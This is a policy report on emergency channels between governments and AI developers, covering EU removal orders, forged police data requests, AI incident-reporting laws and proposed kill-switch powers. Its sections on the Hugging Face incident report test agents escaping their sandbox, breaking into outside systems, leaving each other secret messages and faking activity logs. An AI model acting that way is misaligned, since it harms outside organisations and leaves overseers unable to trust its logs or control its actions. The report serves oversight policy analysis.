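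Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a Spanish authority orders a platform based in Ireland to remove a post. The platform has until 3 a.m. to do so. If the web address in the order contains an obvious error, the platform reports it on a standard form, and the hour starts when it receives the correction. If a technical failure outside the platform's control makes removal impossible, the hour starts when the failure ends.

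Even if the platform thinks the post is journalism, it has to take it down. It then has until 2 a.m. on Monday to ask the Irish authority for a review. If the platform asks right at the deadline, the authority has until 2 a.m. on Thursday to decide whether the order seriously or manifestly breaks the regulation or violates fundamental rights. If the authority finds that it does, the order lapses and the platform must immediately restore the post. The user who posted it can also ask for a review, and either the user or the platform can challenge the order in the Spanish courts.

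Grid operators also have to comply with an order first and contest it afterwards, but the platform in this example gets an answer within five days, while Anthropic waited nearly three weeks. However, the EU's fast review covers only cross-border orders. A Spanish platform with an order from a Spanish authority would have to go to court, which would probably take much longer.

Providers that systematically or persistently miss the one-hour limit face fines of up to 4% of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers must also promptly tell the police or prosecutors, without waiting to be asked, if they learn of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life.

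### How many orders, and how fast

Spain sent the first two orders on 24 April 2023 to Telegram and the Internet Archive, which each removed the content in less than an hour. By the end of that year, six countries had issued at least 349 orders, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Germany sent 249 of them after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October.

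The number of removal orders has grown since then. Member states issued more than 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), which reports on a Commission evaluation. As of April 2025, providers had taken the content down in 92% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how often they did so within the hour.

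Better evidence about speed comes from the Netherlands. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), an official review, found that providers had met the deadline for almost all of the roughly 330 orders the Dutch authority sent in 2024 and 2025. The authority had not fined anyone. Large platforms had the staff and systems to comply, but smaller ones could find it harder. The authority also had trouble reaching providers with no office or representative in Europe.

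Most of the delay came before the authority sent an order. Its staff had to find the content by hand, assess it legally, and check with the police that removing it wouldn't disrupt an investigation. WODC recommends automated detection, partly so that the authority can find content outside office hours. Providers may therefore be paying for overnight staff when the authority mostly searches during the day.

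Spanish officials had a different problem with Meta, which took orders through a web form instead of giving them a direct contact. They couldn't use the form to send the advance notice before a first order, or to copy the authority in Meta's home country at the same time. An AI developer could avoid this by testing its channel with every kind of message an official might need to send, including a notice that contains no demand.

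European authorities usually begin with a referral, which asks the provider to decide whether certain content breaks the provider's own rules. They sent almost 190,000 referrals in the same period as the 3,400 orders, or about 55 for every order. Many countries send an order only if the referral doesn't work.

### Forged emergencies

Like OpenAI, other companies may disclose user data in an emergency without the usual legal documents. Police ask online services for the data through an emergency data request, as SecurityWeek explains, and criminals have exploited the practice by impersonating police.

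PYMNTS's *FBI Alerts Companies About Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* cites reports from 2022 that hackers were using email accounts and websites associated with police departments. Bloomberg reported that year that Apple and Meta had given hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in 2021 in response to fake emergency requests. Apple's guidelines at the time said it might contact an officer's supervisor to confirm an emergency request, but didn't require staff to do so.

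Some criminals later began selling help with this fraud. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes one who offered to teach the method for $100, another who boasted of controlling government email accounts from more than 25 countries, and a third who offered stolen subpoenas for buyers to use when posing as police. In some requests, the sender warned that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately.

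PayPal rejected one fairly convincing forged request. It was supposedly for a child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI doesn't explain how PayPal recognised the forgery.

OpenAI requires removal demands to come from a government email address, which keeps out casual impostors but wouldn't stop someone who had broken into a real officer's account. The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited are ones the supposed sender would use. A foreign police force, for example, wouldn't normally attach an American subpoena. If doubts remain, the company should contact both the sender and the authority named in the request, looking up the authority's number itself because any number in the message may belong to the criminal. Nuclear plants need a similar procedure to verify warnings of an attack.

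European removal orders are harder to forge. The provider must be able to verify who sent an order and when, and authorities can send orders through PERCI, a platform that Europol, the EU's police agency, launched in July 2023. A criminal couldn't send an order through PERCI with only a stolen email password, but might be able to with an official's stolen PERCI login.

Handing data to an impostor is in one respect worse than suspending a model at an impostor's request, because the AI developer can't get the data back. The developer should therefore never release data before checking who is asking. It should also verify suspension demands, because a callback takes only a few minutes and fits within even a 90-minute deadline.

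### Does a short deadline discourage scrutiny?

Civil-liberties groups worry that a company will obey bad orders if it has only one hour to act and risks a fine. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examined this concern in a January 2026 report based on interviews with 62 experts from authorities, companies, universities and civil society. The regulation gives providers no chance to contest an order before they carry it out. FRA concluded that this, together with the penalties, may lead providers to remove content even when they think the authority is wrong. Small providers are especially likely to trust the authority's judgement.

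Some interviewees said that a provider might act on a referral, which is only a request, without properly assessing it because it expects an order if it refuses. The rules on review and appeal don't apply to referrals, so a user whose post is removed this way has less protection. OpenAI was in a similar position to such a provider when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

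FRA also found that authorities had trouble with the part of the definition that covers glorifying terrorism, which can come close to radical but lawful opinion. It reported that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less attention.

Supporters of the deadline can argue that terrorist videos spread quickly and that a wrongly removed post can be restored. People in every professional group FRA interviewed accepted that some content has to be removed quickly, though some doubted that all of it was equally urgent. Setting a shorter deadline for videos of attacks in progress than for old propaganda would partly answer the objection.

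The Dutch evaluation found no sign of systematic removal of lawful content. The authority estimated that about three-quarters of the content it flagged never led to an order, because the content didn't clearly meet the legal definition or had already disappeared. Several people normally review each case before the authority sends an order. This suggests that much of the protection against bad orders comes from careful officials, since providers have little time to review the orders themselves.

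But nobody has appealed against a Dutch order, so no court has checked whether the authority interprets the law correctly. The Commission also knew of no challenges to the orders issued by the end of 2023. The orders could all have been good, or the people affected may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble. FRA's report discusses practical obstacles to appeals and weak incentives to bring them. An unused right to challenge orders is therefore poor evidence that they are scrutinised.

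Transparency reports are another check. A provider that acts on terrorist content must publish a report each year on how much it removed, how many orders it couldn't carry out and why, and how complaints and court cases ended. Authorities must publish their own figures, leaving out anything that would harm an investigation or national security. Irish police disclosed that they had issued one order in 2025 and that the content was removed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

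Such reports can't show whether a particular removal was right, and they can arrive late. EDRi (2024), a European digital-rights group, noted that the European Commission published its first report on the regulation more than eight months late. Still, reports like these would give the public more reliable information than the anonymous accounts of June 2026. An AI developer could publish how many requests it received to restrict a model, how many it refused and how quickly it acted on the rest. The Commission has said it will consider revising the regulation based on its 2026 evaluation.

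### The same demands at AI companies

The Global Network Initiative is an organisation of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups concerned with privacy and free expression. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises one of the organisation's discussions about what governments ask of companies that host AI models.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said AI companies may store users' prompts, whole conversations and inferences about the people who wrote them. AI agents connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and login details. A forged emergency request to an AI company could therefore expose far more than the addresses and phone numbers that Apple and Meta disclosed in response to such requests.

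A company can disclose only what it has kept and can link to a user, so deleting conversations sooner limits the damage from a forged request. But participants acknowledged that stored data also helps companies improve their models and make them safer. A developer that deletes everything quickly would have less information when it suspects a user is planning violence.

Police can also start from a prompt and ask the company who typed it, which Abdalla calls a reverse search. In one American case, the government tried to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover officer in an anonymous chat. Abdalla thinks this request was suitably narrow and helped solve a disturbing child-safety case, but warns that authorities could misuse the technique without safeguards. A duty officer can fairly easily check a warrant for one account, but a request to identify everyone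 who asked about a subject could cover thousands of innocent people. That kind of request should go to a lawyer, even at night.

The one-hour removal order is harder to copy for demands to restrict what a model says or does, because such an order depends on an exact web address. A model writes a new answer each time, so an official can't point to a single item to delete. The company would have to work out which answers the official objects to and then adjust a safety classifier. An hour may be enough to close a named account, but it is probably too short to change a model's behaviour without breaking something else.

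## AI incident reporting: who must tell the government, and how fast

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws require AI developers to report some dangers to the authorities without being asked, as online platforms in the EU must. These duties cover only very severe events, and the state laws probably did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

The laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines together, all require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, disclose information about their models and report certain incidents. Only California's law, SB 53, is in force so far, having taken effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review's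 *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* records that the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July.

### What counts as an incident

The three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four situations:

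- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

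The jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 wouldn't have qualified as a reportable incident under the state laws, because it injured nobody and the model hadn't deceived Anthropic. Anthropic's voluntary promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks therefore goes further than those laws. The Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's ChatGPT account doesn't fit the definition either, since the laws mostly cover what models do, not what users may be planning.

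The EU's definition sets a lower threshold for harm. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

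The Act sets no deadline in days for these developers. The deadlines are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Article 73 of the Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems, and Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only that article.

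### Deadlines and recipients

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force | In force |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Starting event | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
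| Limit | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Receiving office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
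| Staffed at night? | Web portal; no night desk listed | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Named contact with authority? | Not required | Not required | Not required, but auditors check how the company empowers senior staff | Not required; non-EU developers need a representative in the EU |

In California and Illinois, the 24-hour notice goes to an appropriate police or public safety authority, which may not be the office that receives the ordinary report.

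Suppose all four laws were in force and a developer learned at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that someone had used stolen weights in an attack that put people in hospital. If more people were in imminent danger, the developer would have until 2 a.m. on Sunday to tell the police or another suitable authority. The Illinois and New York reports would be due by 2 a.m. on Tuesday. The EU report would be due by Thursday, or by Monday if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. California's emergency office might not get its report until the Sunday two weeks later.

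Fisher Phillips, a law firm, says New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which leaves the same loophole that Toyota had. Illinois' wording is harder to exploit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the clock starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident occurred, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. But a company could reasonably spend weeks deciding whether a model's behaviour was deceptive, and so whether the facts pointed to a critical safety incident at all.

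### Nobody named at either end

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for reports under SB 53, offers a secure web portal and a QR code but lists no hours and no telephone number for urgent reports. The same agency runs a warning centre that takes calls about other emergencies day and night, but the page doesn't direct developers there. A portal is adequate for a report due in 15 days. For a 24-hour notice, the developer has to work out which authority is appropriate, possibly in the middle of the night, whereas the captain of a leaking tanker has one federal hotline to call.

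None of the four laws requires a company to name someone officials can reach at any hour who has the authority to restrict a model. The Illinois law comes closest. It requires audits to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety framework, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor could use that wording to ask whether the person on duty can restrict a model, but a company could also satisfy it with a vice president who works only office hours. The law also requires developers to publish a way to contact them, as Clark Hill notes, though a general web form would probably meet this requirement.

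The EU requires a developer based elsewhere to appoint an authorised representative, who keeps documents for the AI Office and cooperates with it. This role is weaker than that of the legal representative under the EU's terrorist content rules, who must be able to comply with orders.

The laws therefore give companies a way to report to the government, but they do not create a standing channel that works in both directions. None of them provides a number that officials could call to reach Anthropic urgently, as they wanted to on 12 June.

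### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and the models confined to an isolated environment. Agents running on the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

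| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an internal service has been compromised and take it offline. Hacking tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
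| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and attributes it to an autonomous AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
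| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to its own models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's security team separately found the activity on OpenAI's network. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the damage while OpenAI had the evidence of its cause, so neither could have given a government a full account. A reporting system therefore needs to accept reports from victims too. California's system does this by letting members of the public use the same portal as developers.

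A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It isn't public which ones it told, or when.

The alert of 27 June shows that a company can have staff on call and still fail to act in time. The technical report says only that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, so it's unclear whether they could have ordered a stop. Pausing an internal test for a day loses some research time but affects no customers, so it is about the easiest decision a developer could delegate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It has promised to define which model behaviours staff must escalate and to clarify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems and notify the people affected.

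These admissions are fairly credible because they are unflattering, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked the full account. METR and Redwood Research, two research nonprofits, examined how the models behaved. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

### Which duties applied

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

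Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception part of the definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its requirements. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. The break-in happened during a test, but the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exception for tests more broadly and reports that the law excludes the kind OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute's wording better. The hardest requirement to meet is that the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk, since the link from this hack to mass casualties is rather remote.

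In late August, after Snow spoke, METR and Redwood added to the evidence of deception by reporting that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Their report does little to show that the catastrophic-risk requirement was met, so Snow's conclusion may well be right. The later evidence also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets the definition until someone has done the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

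The EU duty is also uncertain. The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches. One of the two models was also an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI didn't report a separate incident that happened in May 2026, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The paper suggests that the unclear definition may be part of the reason.

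If the duties had applied, OpenAI would have had little trouble meeting the deadlines, since it told the public on 21 July. Counted from 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have ended on 23 July, the EU's five-day limit on 25 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August.

A deadline that ran from an earlier event might have made more difference. If OpenAI had been obliged to report unexplained behaviour, as nuclear plants are in an emergency, even a 72-hour limit would have produced a report on the 27 June alert by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Even if a state agency had done nothing with the report, someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to read it first, and the company says that in early July the significance of the agents' communications wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

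### The first year of SB 53

There is no public record of any developer filing a critical safety incident report under SB 53, but these reports are exempt from California's public records law, so some may have been filed. Cal OES must publish anonymised, combined figures every year, starting in 2027.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local also reports that the law didn't cover later disclosures that Anthropic and Meta agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

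California has learned more from investigating than from the reporting system. On 16 November, its attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then refused to provide details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and notified affected organisations, and that every major AI company has the same problem. If the figure is right, most of these events were presumably minor, but the state had no routine way to find out whether they were.

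Officials might have learned little even from a required report. SB 53 calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. OpenAI's first public post contained more than that. The EU asks for much more detail, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the actions the developer recommends to the authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Those recommendations would be useful in an emergency because the developer usually knows best which steps are technically possible.

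### Proposals to widen the duty

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener has an interest in saying so, especially while running for Congress.

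Arnold and Llerena want developers to report surprising behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, even when they involve models the public can't use. The usual objection is that reporting takes staff away from containing the problem, so they would let a developer send a bare notice first and the full report once the incident is over, much as car makers can report a defect before they have a plan for fixing it. They would also allow more time for most events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and keep rapid deadlines for the few that need an immediate response from police or other authorities.

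A wider reporting duty would give the receiving offices more to read. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, so the office has gained at least one specialist.

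Developers may eventually report incidents to the federal government instead of the states. LawAI describes a draft federal bill under which CAISI would administer reporting duties similar to California's and New York's. After its work on Fable 5's safeguards, CAISI could probably judge a technical report faster than a state emergency agency, but it would still need staff to read reports that arrive at night.

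## Government powers to restrict or withdraw an AI model

An incident report helps in an emergency only if a recipient can act on it. As of December 2026, the United States has no law written for withdrawing an AI model. The Commerce Department used export law instead in June, and politicians in Washington and California have since proposed more direct powers. The European Union already has such a power.

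### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Anthropic shut down Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

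A developer can decline to take part, so there is nothing to appeal against. The order gives officials no power to stop the release, even if they find something dangerous during the 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. That limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order therefore does not rule out licensing in general, and within ten days of it Anthropic faced a new export licence requirement.

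The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that the real question for the industry was how voluntary the review is, given what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary who runs export controls, told a House hearing in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). A developer can still lawfully refuse early access, but it has reason to expect consequences.

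### The legal basis of the June letter

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows "is informed" notices like this letter and is part of a rule about foreign military-intelligence users.

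The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

The main legal doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the customer never receives the model. The essay in the Harvard Law Review accepts that each answer is released to a user, so Commerce might have controlled particular answers that contained sensitive technology. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves and didn't specify any such answers. If Commerce was worried about future answers, it had a further problem, because its own export bureau has said that potential access isn't a release. Bloomberg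 Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as stretching laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to sign off on letters like this one. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call, and that CAISI, in another part of the Commerce Department, handles such assessments.

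He may be right about such letters in general. But the section of the 2018 law that Lutnick cited also sets up an interagency process to identify the emerging technologies it covers, so a court might have asked whether Anthropic's models had gone through it. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, which left the question open. A company suing over a similar letter would also have few grounds, because the same law exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. It would probably have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

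The government can send a letter to one company faster than it can write a general rule, which can take months. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy this way instead of through transparent rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

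### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Developers also have to consider what the government might do to them in another area if they refuse a request. This had already happened to Anthropic. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and refused to change its contract to permit "all lawful use". According to Just Security, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* notes that the designation relied on a procurement law that the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

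The courts have split. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In August a federal court in California found that a designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) records that this ruling still stood in mid-November. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

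Even a company that wins in one court can therefore remain under a designation for months. There is no good public evidence for the speculation, reported by Just Security, that the June letter was further punishment. The government was also divided over Anthropic. Platformer describes one group of officials phasing out the company's models while another tried to expand agencies' access to them. But the suspicion alone could lead other developers to comply with a weak request they would otherwise have questioned.

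The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, but a developer needs much the same ability to suspend a model when officials ask. Military customers may therefore want to know whether the developer's duty officer who can switch off the public model can also switch off theirs.

### Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act

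Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the more drastic step.

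The Act calls these requests, but they are in effect orders, because a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

The procedure seems designed for disputes that last weeks. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make binding any promises the company offers there. Before a measure takes effect, the company normally has at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this in an urgent case. The article sets no maximum length for a withdrawal. If the Commission fines the company, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

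This procedure would have given Anthropic more opportunity to argue its case than it had on 12 June. In a real emergency, officials would have to rely on the exception for urgency.

### Two American proposals

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating to lawmakers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page draft, last edited on 29 September, as visibly unfinished, with some time limits and penalties still in brackets or blank. It does not name Anthropic, but a spokesperson confirmed that it represents the company's proposals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

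| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage |
| Evidence | The secretary's own determination, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A detailed case from the Commerce Department, which the court judges without deferring to it |
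| Duration | No end date | 45 days at first |
| Challenge | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | The court decides before any suspension begins |
| Status | In a House committee in late November | Not introduced in Congress; Anthropic promised in October to revise part of it |

Lieu and Moran argue that no law requires developers to keep a working way to stop their models, and that the government needs a clear process for ordering a shutdown. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The criticism is fair, because the export law led to a nationality rule that Anthropic couldn't apply.

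Their bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering a model to others through a hosted service, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million. A large cloud reseller might also meet that definition, in which case officials could send it an order directly. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could cut off one account or shut down the whole model.

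If the secretary orders a suspension at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the company must shut the model off, preserve its weights and records, and tell users as far as it can. The company has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the model stays off in the meantime. If it asks at the last minute, the secretary has until 6 p.m. the following Friday to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. This is much faster than the June dispute. But the secretary reviews the order personally, whereas under the EU's rules on terrorist content a platform can ask the authority in its home country to review a foreign order.

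The bill's definition of a covered incident is a poor fit for the events that inspired it. It includes a model killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour, interfering with a shutdown, or hiding its actions from a monitor, as well as loss of control. Each counts only if it happens outside structured testing. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak during testing, and the model hadn't hurt anyone or resisted a shutdown, so the secretary probably couldn't have issued an order.

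Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in also began inside a test and that one of the models involved was unreleased. The break-in might not count as testing under the bill, whose definition requires a controlled environment, because the agents had escaped theirs. Still, Lieu's office seems to overstate the bill's reach when it claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by both incidents.

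An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory kill switches would create security weaknesses. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to let the US government decode messages. The comparison only partly fits, because the bill leaves the switch with the company and lets officials order its use. An intruder who reached the switch could still shut down a service that hospitals or banks rely on, so the company would have to guard the switch well.

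Anthropic's draft would make a shutdown much harder to order. Its threshold counts injuries as well as deaths, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), though some headlines gave it as 50 deaths. The Commerce Department would still have struggled to meet it in June, because weaker public models could find the same software flaws. The government would also have to make a detailed case in court, which would have given Anthropic the evidence it complained of not having, but would take time. A judge can act within a day in an emergency, but only if the government's lawyers have a case ready.

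Safety advocates attacked the draft when it leaked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it requires the court to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and sees it as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. Calvin's objection is strong, and lawmakers could meet it by adding a sentence.

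On 10 June, two days before the government used a blocking power against it in the shutdown, Anthropic proposed giving the government legal authority to block models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026). After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

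Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass his bill before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

### Unclear triggers, in California and elsewhere

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names a decision-maker but is less clear about when a shutdown would be justified. A model's "concealment" of an "intention" from a monitor counts as a covered incident even if no harm results, and the bill doesn't explain how officials would establish what a model intended. An official who wanted to act could probably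 find an incident of this kind in many advanced models, while a jailbreak that helped a criminal might not qualify.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible kill switches at each layer of the technology, and what a switch turns off depends on the layer. Stopping a data centre, for example, affects everything that runs there.

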